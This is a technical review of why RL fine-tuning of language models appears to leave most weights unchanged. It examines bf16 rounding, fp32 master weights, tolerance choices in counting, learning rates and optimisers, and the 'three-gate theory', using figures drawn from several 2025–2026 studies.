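When training keeps a higher-precision master copy of the weights, small steps add up there and appear in the bf16 weights once their total is large enough to change the rounded value. Without a master copy, rounding discards each small step, so they never add up. After 20 small steps the bf16 values can still be the same in both cases, so a zero in the difference between two bf16 checkpoints can mean either that the weight barely moved or that rounding erased every update to it.

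### Dense gradients, sparse changes

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured this effect in five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights, trained on competition mathematics with GRPO. After every step, they compared the bf16 weights, bit for bit, with those from the step before. Although about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same. Even the steps that changed the most weights left more than 98% unchanged.

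Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, accounts for much of this. For each weight it keeps a running average of recent gradients, $\hat m$, and another of their squares, $\hat v$. With learning rate $\eta$ and a tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero, it changes the weight by an amount of size

$$|\Delta w| = \eta\,\frac{|\hat m|}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

Multiplying all the gradients by 100 multiplies both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by 100, so the size of the gradients cancels out. If a weight's gradient stays constant, the step is about $\eta$. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $\hat m$ averages out and the step is close to zero. A step can exceed $\eta$ when gradients suddenly grow, because $\hat v$ reacts more slowly than $\hat m$, but only up to a limit. Leaving aside weight decay, which some optimisers add separately, the long-run limit is

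$$|\Delta w| \le \eta\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_2}}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the two averages forget old gradients. This comes to $10\eta$ with the default settings of PyTorch, a common training library, and $1.41\eta$ with settings that several large model developers use.

The learning rate largely determines which weights can change in one step. Half the gap between adjacent bf16 values is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's magnitude, so rounding usually erases a step of size $\eta$ if the weight is larger than about $256\eta$. At Miahi and Belilovsky's learning rate of 0.000003, that threshold is 0.00077, and 95 to 98% of the weights in their models exceed it.

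The first 20 steps of each run tested the effect of the learning rate, which rose from zero to its full value. The share of unchanged weights started near 100%, fell to about 98% as the learning rate peaked, and then settled at 99 to 99.5%. RL usually needs lower learning rates than SFT to stay stable, and in these experiments rates above roughly 0.000005 caused trouble. Learning rates may therefore explain some of the difference in sparsity between RL and SFT.

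An appendix describes Miahi and Belilovsky's main runs as pure bf16, which would mean that steps too small to change a weight were lost. They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with fp32 master weights, which can accumulate such steps, and more than 99.4% of its bf16 weights still did not change at each step. Sparsity per step is therefore weak evidence of whether small steps accumulate. It does suggest that most steps are well below $\eta$ or partly cancel. If a weight of 0.02 moved by the full 0.000003 in the same direction at every step, it would reach a new bf16 value every 41 steps, so about 2.5% of such weights would change at each step, compared with the less than 0.6% of all weights that did.

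Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, looked at the weights of a single GRPO run of Qwen3-30B-A3B in four number formats. They counted the weights that changed each time the trainer sent new weights to the machines generating answers.

| Format | Significant bits | Weights changed per synchronisation |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 (master weights) | 24 | 99.46% |
| fp16 | 11 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 8 | 0.61% |
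| fp8 | 3 or 4, depending on the variant | 0.07% |

All four rows describe the same training, so a claim that RL changes under 1% of the weights at a time is meaningless without the number format. Other RL methods gave nearly the same bf16 figure, and at least 98% of bf16 weights stayed unchanged in models with 8 to 671 billion weights.

The changes were spread across the model, with at least one in about 95% of its tensors (blocks of weights such as matrices). By the tenth synchronisation, roughly three quarters of the weights that changed had changed before. Rounding would produce this pattern if the smallest weights, which have the narrowest gaps between representable values, repeatedly crossed into new values. Because the same weights can change more than once, adding up the changes at each step does not give the sparsity of a whole training run.

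A more direct test is to remove the rounding. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found sparse updates when they trained in bf16. When they repeated the training in fp32, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. They give no figures for this comparison, but it fits the near-total change in the fp32 master weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The zeros in a bf16 difference therefore show that most changes were small relative to the weights, but they are poor evidence that RL changes only a small set of weights.

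### When rounding erases the training

Altaf first fine-tuned with the weights stored in bf16. In those runs, 77 to 98% of the weights never changed, and the apparent update was an artefact of rounding. Altaf discarded the runs and started again with fp32 weights. After this training, at most about one weight in 100,000 was unchanged.

Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with and without master weights, using the same data and random seed, for both SFT and DPO at three learning rates. Without master weights, 99% of the weights could not move at a learning rate of 5e-7, 90 to 91% at 5e-6, and 36 to 46% at 5e-5. At the two lower rates, the runs with master weights moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far as those without.

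Rounding also created a false pattern. Because only small weights could move, the largest changes seemed to fall on weights to which the model's outputs were especially sensitive. The pattern did not appear in training with fp32 master weights, so a researcher with only the bf16 runs could have mistaken it for a real effect of fine-tuning.

The problem is common in robotics. Vision-language-action models take camera images and instructions and output a robot's movements. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) examined 12 open codebases for training these models. In nine, a default or documented recipe kept trainable weights in bf16 with no master copy. Five of the nine trained LoRA adapters, at learning rates high enough for a full-sized step to survive rounding. The other four trained whole weight matrices, where rounding erases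 many full-sized steps.

Singh then fine-tuned two models, SmolVLA and π0.5, with and without fp32 storage and tested them on handling objects in a simulator. Each trained model made 500 attempts:

| Model | Learning rate | Success, most weights only in bf16 | Success, all trainable weights in fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.0001 (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.00001 | 4.3% | 49.3% |
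| π0.5 | 0.000025 (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5 | 0.0000025 | 5.1% | 80.9% |

The difference in success was hard to predict from the training loss. For π0.5 at the lower rate, the loss fell to 0.25 without the fp32 weights and 0.19 with them, but one model succeeded 16 times as often as the other.

The very large gaps at low learning rates come from models that needed more training even with fp32 weights. At SmolVLA's default rate, the gap shrank to 4.2 points when the robot planned again after every 10 actions instead of every 50. bf16 storage also acts somewhat like a lower learning rate, so raising the rate might close part of the gap, but Singh did not test this. Even with these caveats, the results make it unsafe to assume from the identical scores in *RL's Razor* that rounding never affects what a model learns.

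Language models can fail badly too. In *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned ternary models, whose weights take only three values when the model runs but need finer values during training. In one run, keeping those finer values in bf16 produced a model that scored 0.2% on GSM8K, 59 points lower than with fp32 training. They do not present this extreme case as typical.

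Comparing training with fp32 master weights to training with weights kept only in bf16 at the same learning rate isn't necessarily fair. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, trained only the last $k$ layers of a model and searched for the best rate at each $k$. The best rate fell roughly as $1/k$ with fp32 master weights, but as $1/\sqrt{k}$ with bf16 weights alone.

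Their explanation starts from how much one step reduces the loss. With fp32 weights, the reduction is roughly proportional to $k\eta$, so keeping it steady as $k$ grows means lowering $\eta$ in proportion to $1/k$. With bf16 weights, a lower $\eta$ makes each change smaller, and fewer changes survive rounding. The reduction is then proportional to $k\eta^2$, so $\eta$ only has to fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. This also helps explain why Singh's gaps widened so much when the learning rate fell by a factor of ten.

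### Which copies to compare

A released checkpoint can have unchanged weights even if its developers trained with master weights. Shiromani repeated the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B twice with fp32 master weights and rounded the results to bf16 only at the end. The rounded models shared 47.8% and 47.9% of their weights with the starting model, and the released model shares 47.9%. Rounding when the file is saved is therefore enough to explain the released model's unchanged weights. Someone with only the released files would need the training settings or an fp32 checkpoint to tell whether updates were lost at that point or during training.

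An fp32 checkpoint shows more of what the optimiser did, but it may not behave like the model people use. In most RL systems, a bf16 copy generates the answers that are rewarded, while the optimiser updates the fp32 master. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, estimate that the bf16 copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master in their runs. When they tested both on the same problems, the bf16 copy solved 59.8% of HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, and the master from the same step solved 9.1%. In five of nine runs, the master trailed by at least 12 points at one or more checkpoints, and in two of those runs it trailed by that much at the final checkpoint.

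Each weight in the master differs from its bf16 copy by at most half the gap between neighbouring bf16 values, but together these differences can ruin a model. They can also be useful. In another experiment, one optimiser step raised an fp32 model's accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 17% to 84%, while the bf16 copy was still at 19% after three steps. All the models had at most four billion weights and ran on one training implementation, so the size of the effect in larger models or other implementations is uncertain.

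The bf16 weights are the right ones to compare when explaining a deployed bf16 model, because they produce its behaviour. Studying how training moves weights requires the fp32 master weights.

Comparing checkpoints stored in different formats causes a different error. Most fp32 values have no exact equivalent in bf16, so saving an fp32 model in bf16 and subtracting the original will typically make over 99.99% of the weights appear to have changed, even without any training. This can easily happen with the OLMo models because the correct parent of the SFT model is stored in fp32. Converting both checkpoints to the coarser format before subtracting avoids the error.

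After that, the safest test for an unchanged weight is exact equality. Some researchers instead ignore differences below a fixed tolerance. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) criticises this as unreliable because the gap between neighbouring bf16 values varies with the size of the weight. With a tolerance of 0.00001, a weight of 0.001 could move to the next bf16 value and still count as unchanged, since the gap there is only 0.0000076. For a weight of 0.02, any change that bf16 can record is far above the tolerance.

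### Checklist before measuring an update

1. Compute the cosine between the two models' weights and the relative size of their difference. If the cosine is below about 0.99, find out whether long further training explains it, and use the documentation to confirm the exact parent.
2. Look up the number format of each file, and convert both to the coarser one before subtracting.
3. Count the weights that are exactly equal, and report the number format, the learning rate and the number of steps between the checkpoints alongside the count.
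4. Find out whether training kept fp32 master weights. Check the weights' data type in the running program if possible. Singh at first judged SmolVLA's default safe from its code, but at run time it kept 96.6 million of its 99.9 million trainable weights in bf16.
5. In a new experiment, keep the trainable weights in fp32 and count how many never moved. If the share is large, look for rounding before proposing a theory about fine-tuning.
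6. If both fp32 and bf16 copies exist, test the behaviour of the copy whose weights are under study.

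## Counting the weights that changed

The simplest way to measure sparsity is to count the weights that are identical in the parent and child checkpoints, with both in the same number format. Mukherjee and colleagues did this in 2025 for ten pairs of publicly released models, and much of the later work on sparse RL updates either builds on their numbers or disputes them. Four of the pairs came from on-policy RL with GRPO, PPO (an older method that trains a second model to predict rewards) or PRIME (which also rewards individual steps in an answer). The other six came from off-policy preference training with DPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO.

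### Sparse after RL, dense after SFT

Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than a tolerance $\tau$ of 0.00001. The share of unchanged weights was therefore

$$s_\tau(\theta^0, \theta^1) = \frac{\#\{i : |\theta^1_i - \theta^0_i| \le \tau\}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of weights. With $\tau = 0$ this is the ordinary definition of update sparsity.

In each of the ten pairs, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of GRPO with no SFT beforehand, kept 86.0% of its base model's weights. None of the developers had restricted which weights could change or penalised dense updates. By contrast, SFT left only 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged in three models.

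The RL changes were spread across the layers. In the DPO and PRIME models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined matrix by matrix, nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights. The exception was the layer normalisation weights, which rescale the signals entering each block and hardly changed. Rounding could explain this, because these weights are usually much larger than those in the matrices. At PRIME's learning rate of 5e-7, a weight of 0.5 would need about 3,900 full-sized steps in the same direction to round up to the next bf16 value.

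Over 21 checkpoints of the PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell and then levelled off at around 80%. About 8% of the weights changed at some point and later returned to their original values, while roughly 70% showed no change at any checkpoint. Most of that 70% had probably moved by too little to show in bf16, since nearly all weights receive non-zero gradients in RL and nearly all fp32 master weights move. Mukherjee and colleagues describe these weights as untouched, which bf16 checkpoints can't establish.

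### How the tolerance hides changes

The tolerance also hides some changes that bf16 does record. A weight near 0.0005 can move by two bf16 values, or 0.0000076, and still count as unchanged. Above about 0.002, the gap between neighbouring values is wider than the tolerance, so every change bf16 records is counted. These errors therefore occur only in small weights, and they always make the update look sparser than it is.

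*The Path Not Taken* argues that the method can also overcount changes, by treating 1024.001 and 1024.002 as different although both round to 1024 in bf16. That can't happen when both checkpoints are already in bf16, because the format can't represent either number.

An appendix to the original study shows how much the tolerance matters. There, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the count with a tolerance of 0.00000001, which is practically the same as requiring exact equality:

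| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Mistral ORPO beta | ORPO | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

The figure for DeepSeekMath barely changes, while the one for Math-Shepherd falls by 28 points. Eurus-7B has the sparsest update with the loose tolerance, but its update is less sparse than those of both Tulu models with the tight one.

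*The Path Not Taken* replaces the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight. A weight $w$ counts as unchanged if its new value $\hat w$ satisfies

$$|\hat w - w| \le 0.001 \cdot \max(|w|, |\hat w|)$$

Neighbouring bf16 values differ by at least 0.39% of the larger one, so two different values never pass this test. For non-zero weights, the test gives the same result as checking whether the stored bits are identical.

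With this test, RL left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged in 12 models, and SFT left 0.6 to 18.8% unchanged in three. The lowest RL figures came from two versions of NVIDIA's ProRL, a 1.5B model trained for an unusually long time, over 3,000 steps. Their results are some evidence against a general plateau near 80%. The most informative comparison is between two models that started from Qwen3-14B-Base and reached similar accuracy in mathematics. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged in one, and RL left 68.3% unchanged in the other.

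The RL figures are lower than the original ones partly because the models are different, but the tolerance has a large effect even on the same models. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the 0.00001 tolerance on two 1.5B models that also appear in *The Path Not Taken*. It found 77.4% of the weights unchanged in DeepScaleR and 70.3% in DeepCoder, compared with 53.8% and 45.5% under the stricter test, so the tolerance counted around half of the changed weights as unchanged.

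The often-quoted figure that RL changes 5 to 30% of a model's weights is too low for many models. When weights are compared exactly, the share that changed can range from under a tenth to nearly two thirds. RL usually changes fewer weights than SFT, but there are exceptions. Using the same tolerance for both, Wu and colleagues found an SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and an RL model with only 46.5% unchanged.

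### Retraining only the changed weights

Even if the exact number is uncertain, the changed weights might be the only ones that matter. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by training a model fully, noting which weights had changed, and then starting again from the original model with all other weights frozen. They did this by multiplying the gradient by a mask:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if weight } i \text{ changed in the full run} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

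Training only the weights that full training had changed, with the same data, settings and number of steps, produced a model with 94.0% of its weights equal to those of the fully trained model for DPO, and 90.5% for PRIME. Its scores were slightly higher, averaging 41.9% instead of 40.3% on five reasoning and knowledge tests after DPO, and reaching 72.2% instead of 69.8% on MATH-500 after PRIME. The PRIME difference is only 12 problems out of 500, which chance could easily produce, so it's safer to conclude that training the changed weights alone did about as well as training all of them.

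Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training only the weights inside the mask produces nearly the same model as full training, but most of the agreement is automatic. Weights outside the mask ended the full run within the tolerance of their starting values, and the second run froze them at those values, so they must match. If the full runs were as sparse as the released Tulu and Eurus-2 models, 81.4% and 77.0% of the weights would match for this reason alone. Only about 68% and 59% of the weights inside the mask would then have matched.

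All of the models' weights match within a tolerance of 0.0001, but that is a lenient test. At the learning rate of 5e-7 used in both experiments, a weight needs 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move that far. Many weights probably never did, so the untrained model might also have come close to passing.

The experiment also has no comparison with a random mask of the same size. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes one for on-policy distillation, where a model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. On competition mathematics, the best score of R1-Qwen, a 1.5B reasoning model, was 35.5% with full training, 35.1% when only the previously changed weights were trained, and 32.9% with a random selection of the same size. For a vision-language model tested on geometry problems, the corresponding scores were 55.7%, 54.2%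 and 52.3%.

These gaps of about two points suggest that training the changed weights works somewhat better than training random ones. But Adewuyi and colleagues matched full RL by training a random 1% of the weights, and repeated this with 20 different selections. The learning rate may explain the disagreement. Adewuyi and colleagues raised it to 100 times the rate for full training, while Yu and colleagues kept the same training settings for every mask. At Yu and colleagues' rate, the weights in the learned mask had already reached new bf16 values, but most weights in a random mask had not. A higher rate might have eliminated the gap.

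The mask is available only after a full training run, so it can't reduce the compute needed for that first run. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest taking the mask from a method that uses little compute, such as DPO, and reusing part of it for one that uses more, such as PPO. This would be more promising if different runs changed the same weights.

### Do different runs change the same weights?

Two measures of overlap are common. Suppose one run changes the set of weights $A$ and another changes the set $B$. One-sided overlap is the share of one run's changed weights that the other run also changed, while Jaccard overlap divides the shared weights by all the weights that either run changed:

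$$o_A = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|} \qquad\qquad J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two runs each changed a random 40% of the weights, 16% of the weights would change in both runs and 64% in at least one. One-sided overlap would then be 40% (16/40) and Jaccard overlap 25% (16/64) by chance alone. Either measure is hard to interpret without its chance level, which rises as updates become denser.

Mukherjee and colleagues used one-sided overlap, with these results (chance levels in brackets):

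| Difference between the runs | Share of run A's changes also in run B | Share of run B's changes also in run A |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm (DPO and PRIME) | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

Overlap was 1.6 to 2.6 times the chance level. But even when only the random seed differed, about 40% of the weights that changed in one run did not change in the other, so reusing a mask would freeze many weights that the new run would have changed. The seed experiment and the DPO–PRIME comparison used different starting models, so the higher ratio in the last row doesn't mean that changing the algorithm increases overlap.

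*The Path Not Taken* uses Jaccard overlap to compare five RL models trained from the same 1.5B model with different data and algorithms. In the seven matrices of one middle layer, the overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues measure one-sided overlap, so their similar-looking numbers are on a different scale. If two runs change equally many weights, a Jaccard overlap of $J$ corresponds to a one-sided overlap of $2J/(1+J)$. For the query matrix, this gives about 73%, modestly above the 60% expected by chance.

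The chance levels may be too low because they assume that every weight is equally likely to change. Small weights need a much smaller update to reach a new bf16 value, so two runs with unrelated updates would still tend to change the same small weights. A fairer comparison would use random sets with the same mix of large and small weights as the sets of weights that changed.

Two runs that change the same weights may still change them in different ways. Wu and colleagues compared two RL models with the same parent, using one pair of 1.5B models and one pair of 7B models, and found that the cosine similarity between their updates was close to zero in nearly every layer. Knowing which weights one run changed therefore helps to predict which weights another will change, but is little help in predicting whether they will go up or down.

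### Learning from familiar answers

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested possible causes of the sparsity, including the KL penalty, a term in many RL methods that discourages the model's output probabilities from drifting from those of the starting model. Removing it made almost no difference, with 68.8% of the weights unchanged without the penalty and 69.8% with it.

Their preferred explanation is that RL trains on in-distribution data, meaning answers the model might have written itself, which require less change to learn from. On-policy RL always uses such data, and DPO can come close if the model first goes through SFT on the same data.

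This explanation predicts that SFT can be sparse and preference training dense, depending on the data. SFT with rejection sampling, in which a model generates many answers and then trains on the correct ones, left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A version that repeated the procedure over several rounds left 69.4% unchanged. About 7% of the weights were unchanged in two models that Mukherjee and colleagues list as having had DPO on unfamiliar data without suitable SFT first, compared with 81.4% in Tulu 3 8B, which had DPO after SFT.

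The rejection sampling result shows that an update can be sparse without RL. The DPO result is less reliable because it comes from released models, which differ in more than their data. The paper also gives two figures for one of these models, Zephyr-7B-beta (6.8% in the text and 7.7% in a table). The table lists 6.8% for both SFT and DPO on Llama, so one of those entries may be a copying error.

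On-policy distillation trains a model on its own answers, as RL does, but gives feedback on every token, which contains much more information than a single reward. The updates are still sparse, so sparse rewards aren't necessary for a sparse update, although they may make it sparser. Yu and colleagues found that 64 to 83% of the weights stayed unchanged in seven models trained this way, compared with 27 to 29% after SFT on fixed answers in two matched comparisons. In a comparison on Qwen3-8B, *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that 8.1% of the weights stayed unchanged after SFT, 51.6% after on-policy distillation and 77.2% after RLVR.

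Updates can also be sparse when the model trains on answers from its older versions. When Miahi and Belilovsky trained with GRPO on answers from versions up to 31 steps old, over 98.5% of the bf16 weights stayed the same at each step.

### Learning rate and the size of the update

RL typically uses lower learning rates than SFT, so none of these comparisons settles whether the difference comes from the learning rate or the data. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that comparing the two methods can confuse the effect of the learning rate with that of training on the model's own answers.

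To separate the effect of the learning rate from that of who wrote the training answers, they distilled 8B Llama teachers into a 1B Llama student on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The student wrote the answers in some runs and the teacher did in others, but the teacher always gave feedback on every token. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by less than 1e-6. Raising the learning rate from 1e-5 to 5e-5 reduced the share of unchanged weights from 85–90% to 52–60%. Who wrote the answers mattered much less, and in every matched comparison, training on the teacher's answers gave updates at least as sparse as training on the student's.

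This is the best-controlled evidence on the question, and it undermines the idea that on-policy data automatically produce sparse updates. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim about familiar data, because the teacher and student came from the same model family and the teacher's answers may have been fairly familiar to the student. Answers written by humans or by an unrelated model could have a larger effect.

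Unfamiliar data could also move weights further at the same learning rate, by pushing them consistently in one direction. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones and found a cosine similarity of 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL. Successive SFT steps therefore tended to add up, while RL steps had no common direction and would partly cancel. The data and the learning rate could then both influence sparsity by changing how far the weights move in total.

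The measurements by Yu and colleagues fit this account well. They report both the size of each update, relative to the norm of the original weights, and the share of weights that stayed within 0.00001 of their old values:

| Model and training | Relative size of update | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, RL | 0.039% | 88.0% |
| R1-Qwen 1.5B, on-policy distillation | 0.049% | 83.0% |
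| DeepScaleR 1.5B, RL | 0.073% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy self-distillation | 0.17% | 63.7% |
| JustRL 1.5B, RL | 0.50% | 34.7% |
| R1-Qwen 1.5B, SFT (two runs) | 0.72% and 0.83% | 29.0% and 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, large-scale SFT | 11.9% | 3.1% |

The larger the update, the fewer weights stay the same, whatever the training method. Across all 13 models in the study, the only exceptions are among the smallest updates. JustRL is an RL model with an unusually large update, and its sparsity is close to that of the SFT models, which is evidence against sparse updates being a special property of RL.

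Typical RL runs therefore do change fewer weights than typical SFT runs, because they move the weights less and fewer weights reach a new bf16 value. But this doesn't establish that RL confines its changes to a small part of the model, or that rewards make updates sparse. Finding 80% of the weights unchanged mainly shows that the update is small compared with the gaps between bf16 values.

The choice of optimiser can change the count even more than the choice between SFT and RL. *Do We Need Adam?* compares AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adam makes relatively larger updates to weights with small gradients, which helps them reach new bf16 values. After GRPO on mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 55.6% across six benchmarks with AdamW and 55.8% with SGD. AdamW left 91.3% of the weights unchanged,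 and SGD left 99.99% unchanged. These counts again use the 0.00001 tolerance, so they may miss some small changes. The 0.01% counted as changed under SGD is still about 800,000 of the model's eight billion weights, scattered across all its layers.

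## Finding out why reinforcement learning changes some weights and not others

The counts show that RL tends to change weights by small amounts, and that runs from the same starting model change many of the same weights, but they don't show why. Several causes act together in an ordinary training run, so separating their effects requires experiments that vary one cause and keep the others fixed.

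| Possible cause | Experiment that isolates it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to bf16 | Repeat the training in fp32 | Almost every weight changes |
| Low learning rate | Raise the rate | Most of the sparsity disappears |
| Training on the model's own answers | Let a related teacher model write the answers, at the same rate | Little effect on sparsity |
| Explicit KL penalty | Remove it | Almost no effect |
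| Adam's scaling of steps | Use SGD instead | Far fewer weights change |
| Structure of the pretrained matrices | Rearrange them without altering the model's outputs | Different weights change |

*The Path Not Taken* reports the learning-rate result. The optimiser result seems to come from rescaling the steps and not from momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into later ones. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues found that SGD's updates stayed very sparse even with momentum. AdamW and RMSProp, which do rescale the steps, gave much denser updates.

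Small steps and rounding can explain how many weights change, but it is harder to explain which ones do. *The Path Not Taken* proposes a "three-gate theory", in which each RL step changes the model's outputs only slightly, the pretrained matrices steer this change towards particular weights, and rounding hides changes too small to store.

### Why on-policy training changes outputs so little

KL divergence measures how differently two models distribute probability over their answers. For a new model $\pi$ and an old one $\pi_0$, it is

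$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

It is zero if the models are identical, and large if the new model often gives answers that the old one rarely gave.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and two differently worded right answers 30% and 10% of the time. RL can reach full reward by dropping the wrong answer and keeping the right ones in proportion, at 75% and 25%. The KL divergence from the old model is then $\log 2.5$, or 0.92. SFT on demonstrations that always use the rarer wording would also eliminate the wrong answer, but it would push the rarer wording towards 100%, where the divergence is $\log 10$, or 2.30.

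*RL's Razor* proves that, among models that always answer correctly, the one that diverges least from the original model keeps the correct answers in their original relative proportions. It also proves that policy-gradient training converges to the closest always-correct model that the network can represent. The second proof assumes that the network can also represent any mixture of two models it can represent. This is generally false for neural networks, so the proof is only suggestive for language models.

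Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and also learns from wrong answers. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3B model on chemistry questions with four methods in the same paper. GRPO uses the model's own right and wrong answers, while a simpler RL method uses only its right ones. SFT uses right answers from elsewhere, and SimPO uses both right and wrong answers from elsewhere. The two on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the other two with much smaller KL divergence from the starting model, whether or not they used wrong answers. The RL runs had no KL penalty, so on-policy training can keep a model close to its starting point without one. This may be why removing the penalty has so little effect on sparsity.

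However, a small change in outputs need not mean a small change in weights. In a toy version of the experiment with a small image classifier, KL divergence on the new task explained 93 to 96% of the variation in how much the model forgot, depending on which model came first in the formula. Three measures of weight change explained only 34 to 58%. Since forgetting tracked KL divergence so closely, the distance the weights moved must have been only loosely related to KL divergence.

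### From a small change in outputs to a small change in weights

The first part of the three-gate theory tries to make that connection for a single training step. If a step changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the models before and after is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \Delta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a move in each direction. The theory calls this sensitivity curvature. Suppose that the step produces a divergence of at most $K$, and that the curvature is at least $\mu > 0$ in every direction the step uses. Then $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ cannot exceed $K$, which gives, for small steps,

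$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

The same limit applies to the change in any single matrix. $K$ is small because RL reweights answers the model already gives. Many RL methods also clip the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which limits $K$ even without a KL penalty.

The bound depends heavily on the curvature assumption. A large model probably has many directions that barely affect its outputs, and if a step uses any of them, $\mu$ is close to zero and the bound allows a very large move. The bound also covers only one step, so a run of thousands of steps could end far from its starting point. *The Path Not Taken* reports a run without a KL penalty in which the divergence from the starting model rose steadily.

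According to the second part of the theory, RL steps bypass the strong, high-curvature directions that the model acquired in pretraining. A step that is allowed to change the outputs only slightly can go further in directions with low curvature. For example, a limit of $K = 0.005$ allows a move of 0.01 in a direction with curvature 100, but 0.1 in a direction with curvature 1.

Two standard results about matrices support part of this. Let $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2$ be the largest singular value of the update, $\sigma_k$ the $k$-th singular value of the pretrained matrix, and $\sigma_k'$ its value after training. Let $\theta_k$ be the largest angle between the spaces spanned by the $k$ strongest directions before and after. Then

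$$|\sigma_k' - \sigma_k| \le \lVert\Delta W\rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \sin\theta_k \le \frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}$$

A small update therefore can't change the largest singular values much, and it can't rotate their directions much either unless the next singular value is very close. But these inequalities hold for every small update, including one from SFT or one aimed at the strongest direction. Experiments are therefore needed to establish that RL avoids particular directions.

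The third part of the theory, rounding, is the best supported. Hu and colleagues use the whole theory to explain why 99% of bf16 weights stay the same between synchronisations while nearly all the fp32 weights change, but that contrast tests only the rounding part.

### Do RL updates avoid the strong directions?

*The Path Not Taken* compares the singular values and strongest directions of several models' weights before and after training. RL changed both very little and SFT changed them considerably more, including in a comparison of two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base with similar accuracy in mathematics. The singular values and directions also changed very little in models trained with RL to search the web or fix software, and in two trained with DPO and SimPO.

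These comparisons don't match the size of the updates, though, and a larger update has more room to disturb the singular values. Yu and colleagues report both quantities. Their "spectral drift" is the overall change in a matrix's singular values relative to the original values. They also calculated what share of the changed weights belonged to two groups, each containing 10% of all weights. One group was the principal weights, which are the largest entries after rebuilding a matrix from only its strongest directions. The other was the weights closest to zero. All the models here have 1.5 billion weights:

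| Training | Relative size of update | Spectral drift | Principal share of changes | Low-magnitude share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation (R1-Qwen) | 0.049% | 0.0014% | 5.0% | 36.7% |
| RL (DeepScaleR) | 0.073% | 0.0020% | 5.3% | 29.7% |
| RL (JustRL) | 0.50% | 0.20% | 8.4% | 14.4% |
| SFT (R1-Qwen, second run) | 0.72% | 0.014% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| SFT (R1-Qwen, first run) | 0.83% | 0.018% | 8.8% | 11.8% |
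| Large-scale SFT (Qwen2.5-Math) | 11.9% | 3.0% | 10.0% | 10.1% |

The first SFT update is 11 times as large as DeepScaleR's and has nine times the drift, so its size is enough to explain the difference in drift. JustRL is a clear exception to the idea that RL preserves singular values. Its update is smaller than the second SFT run's, but its drift is 14 times as large.

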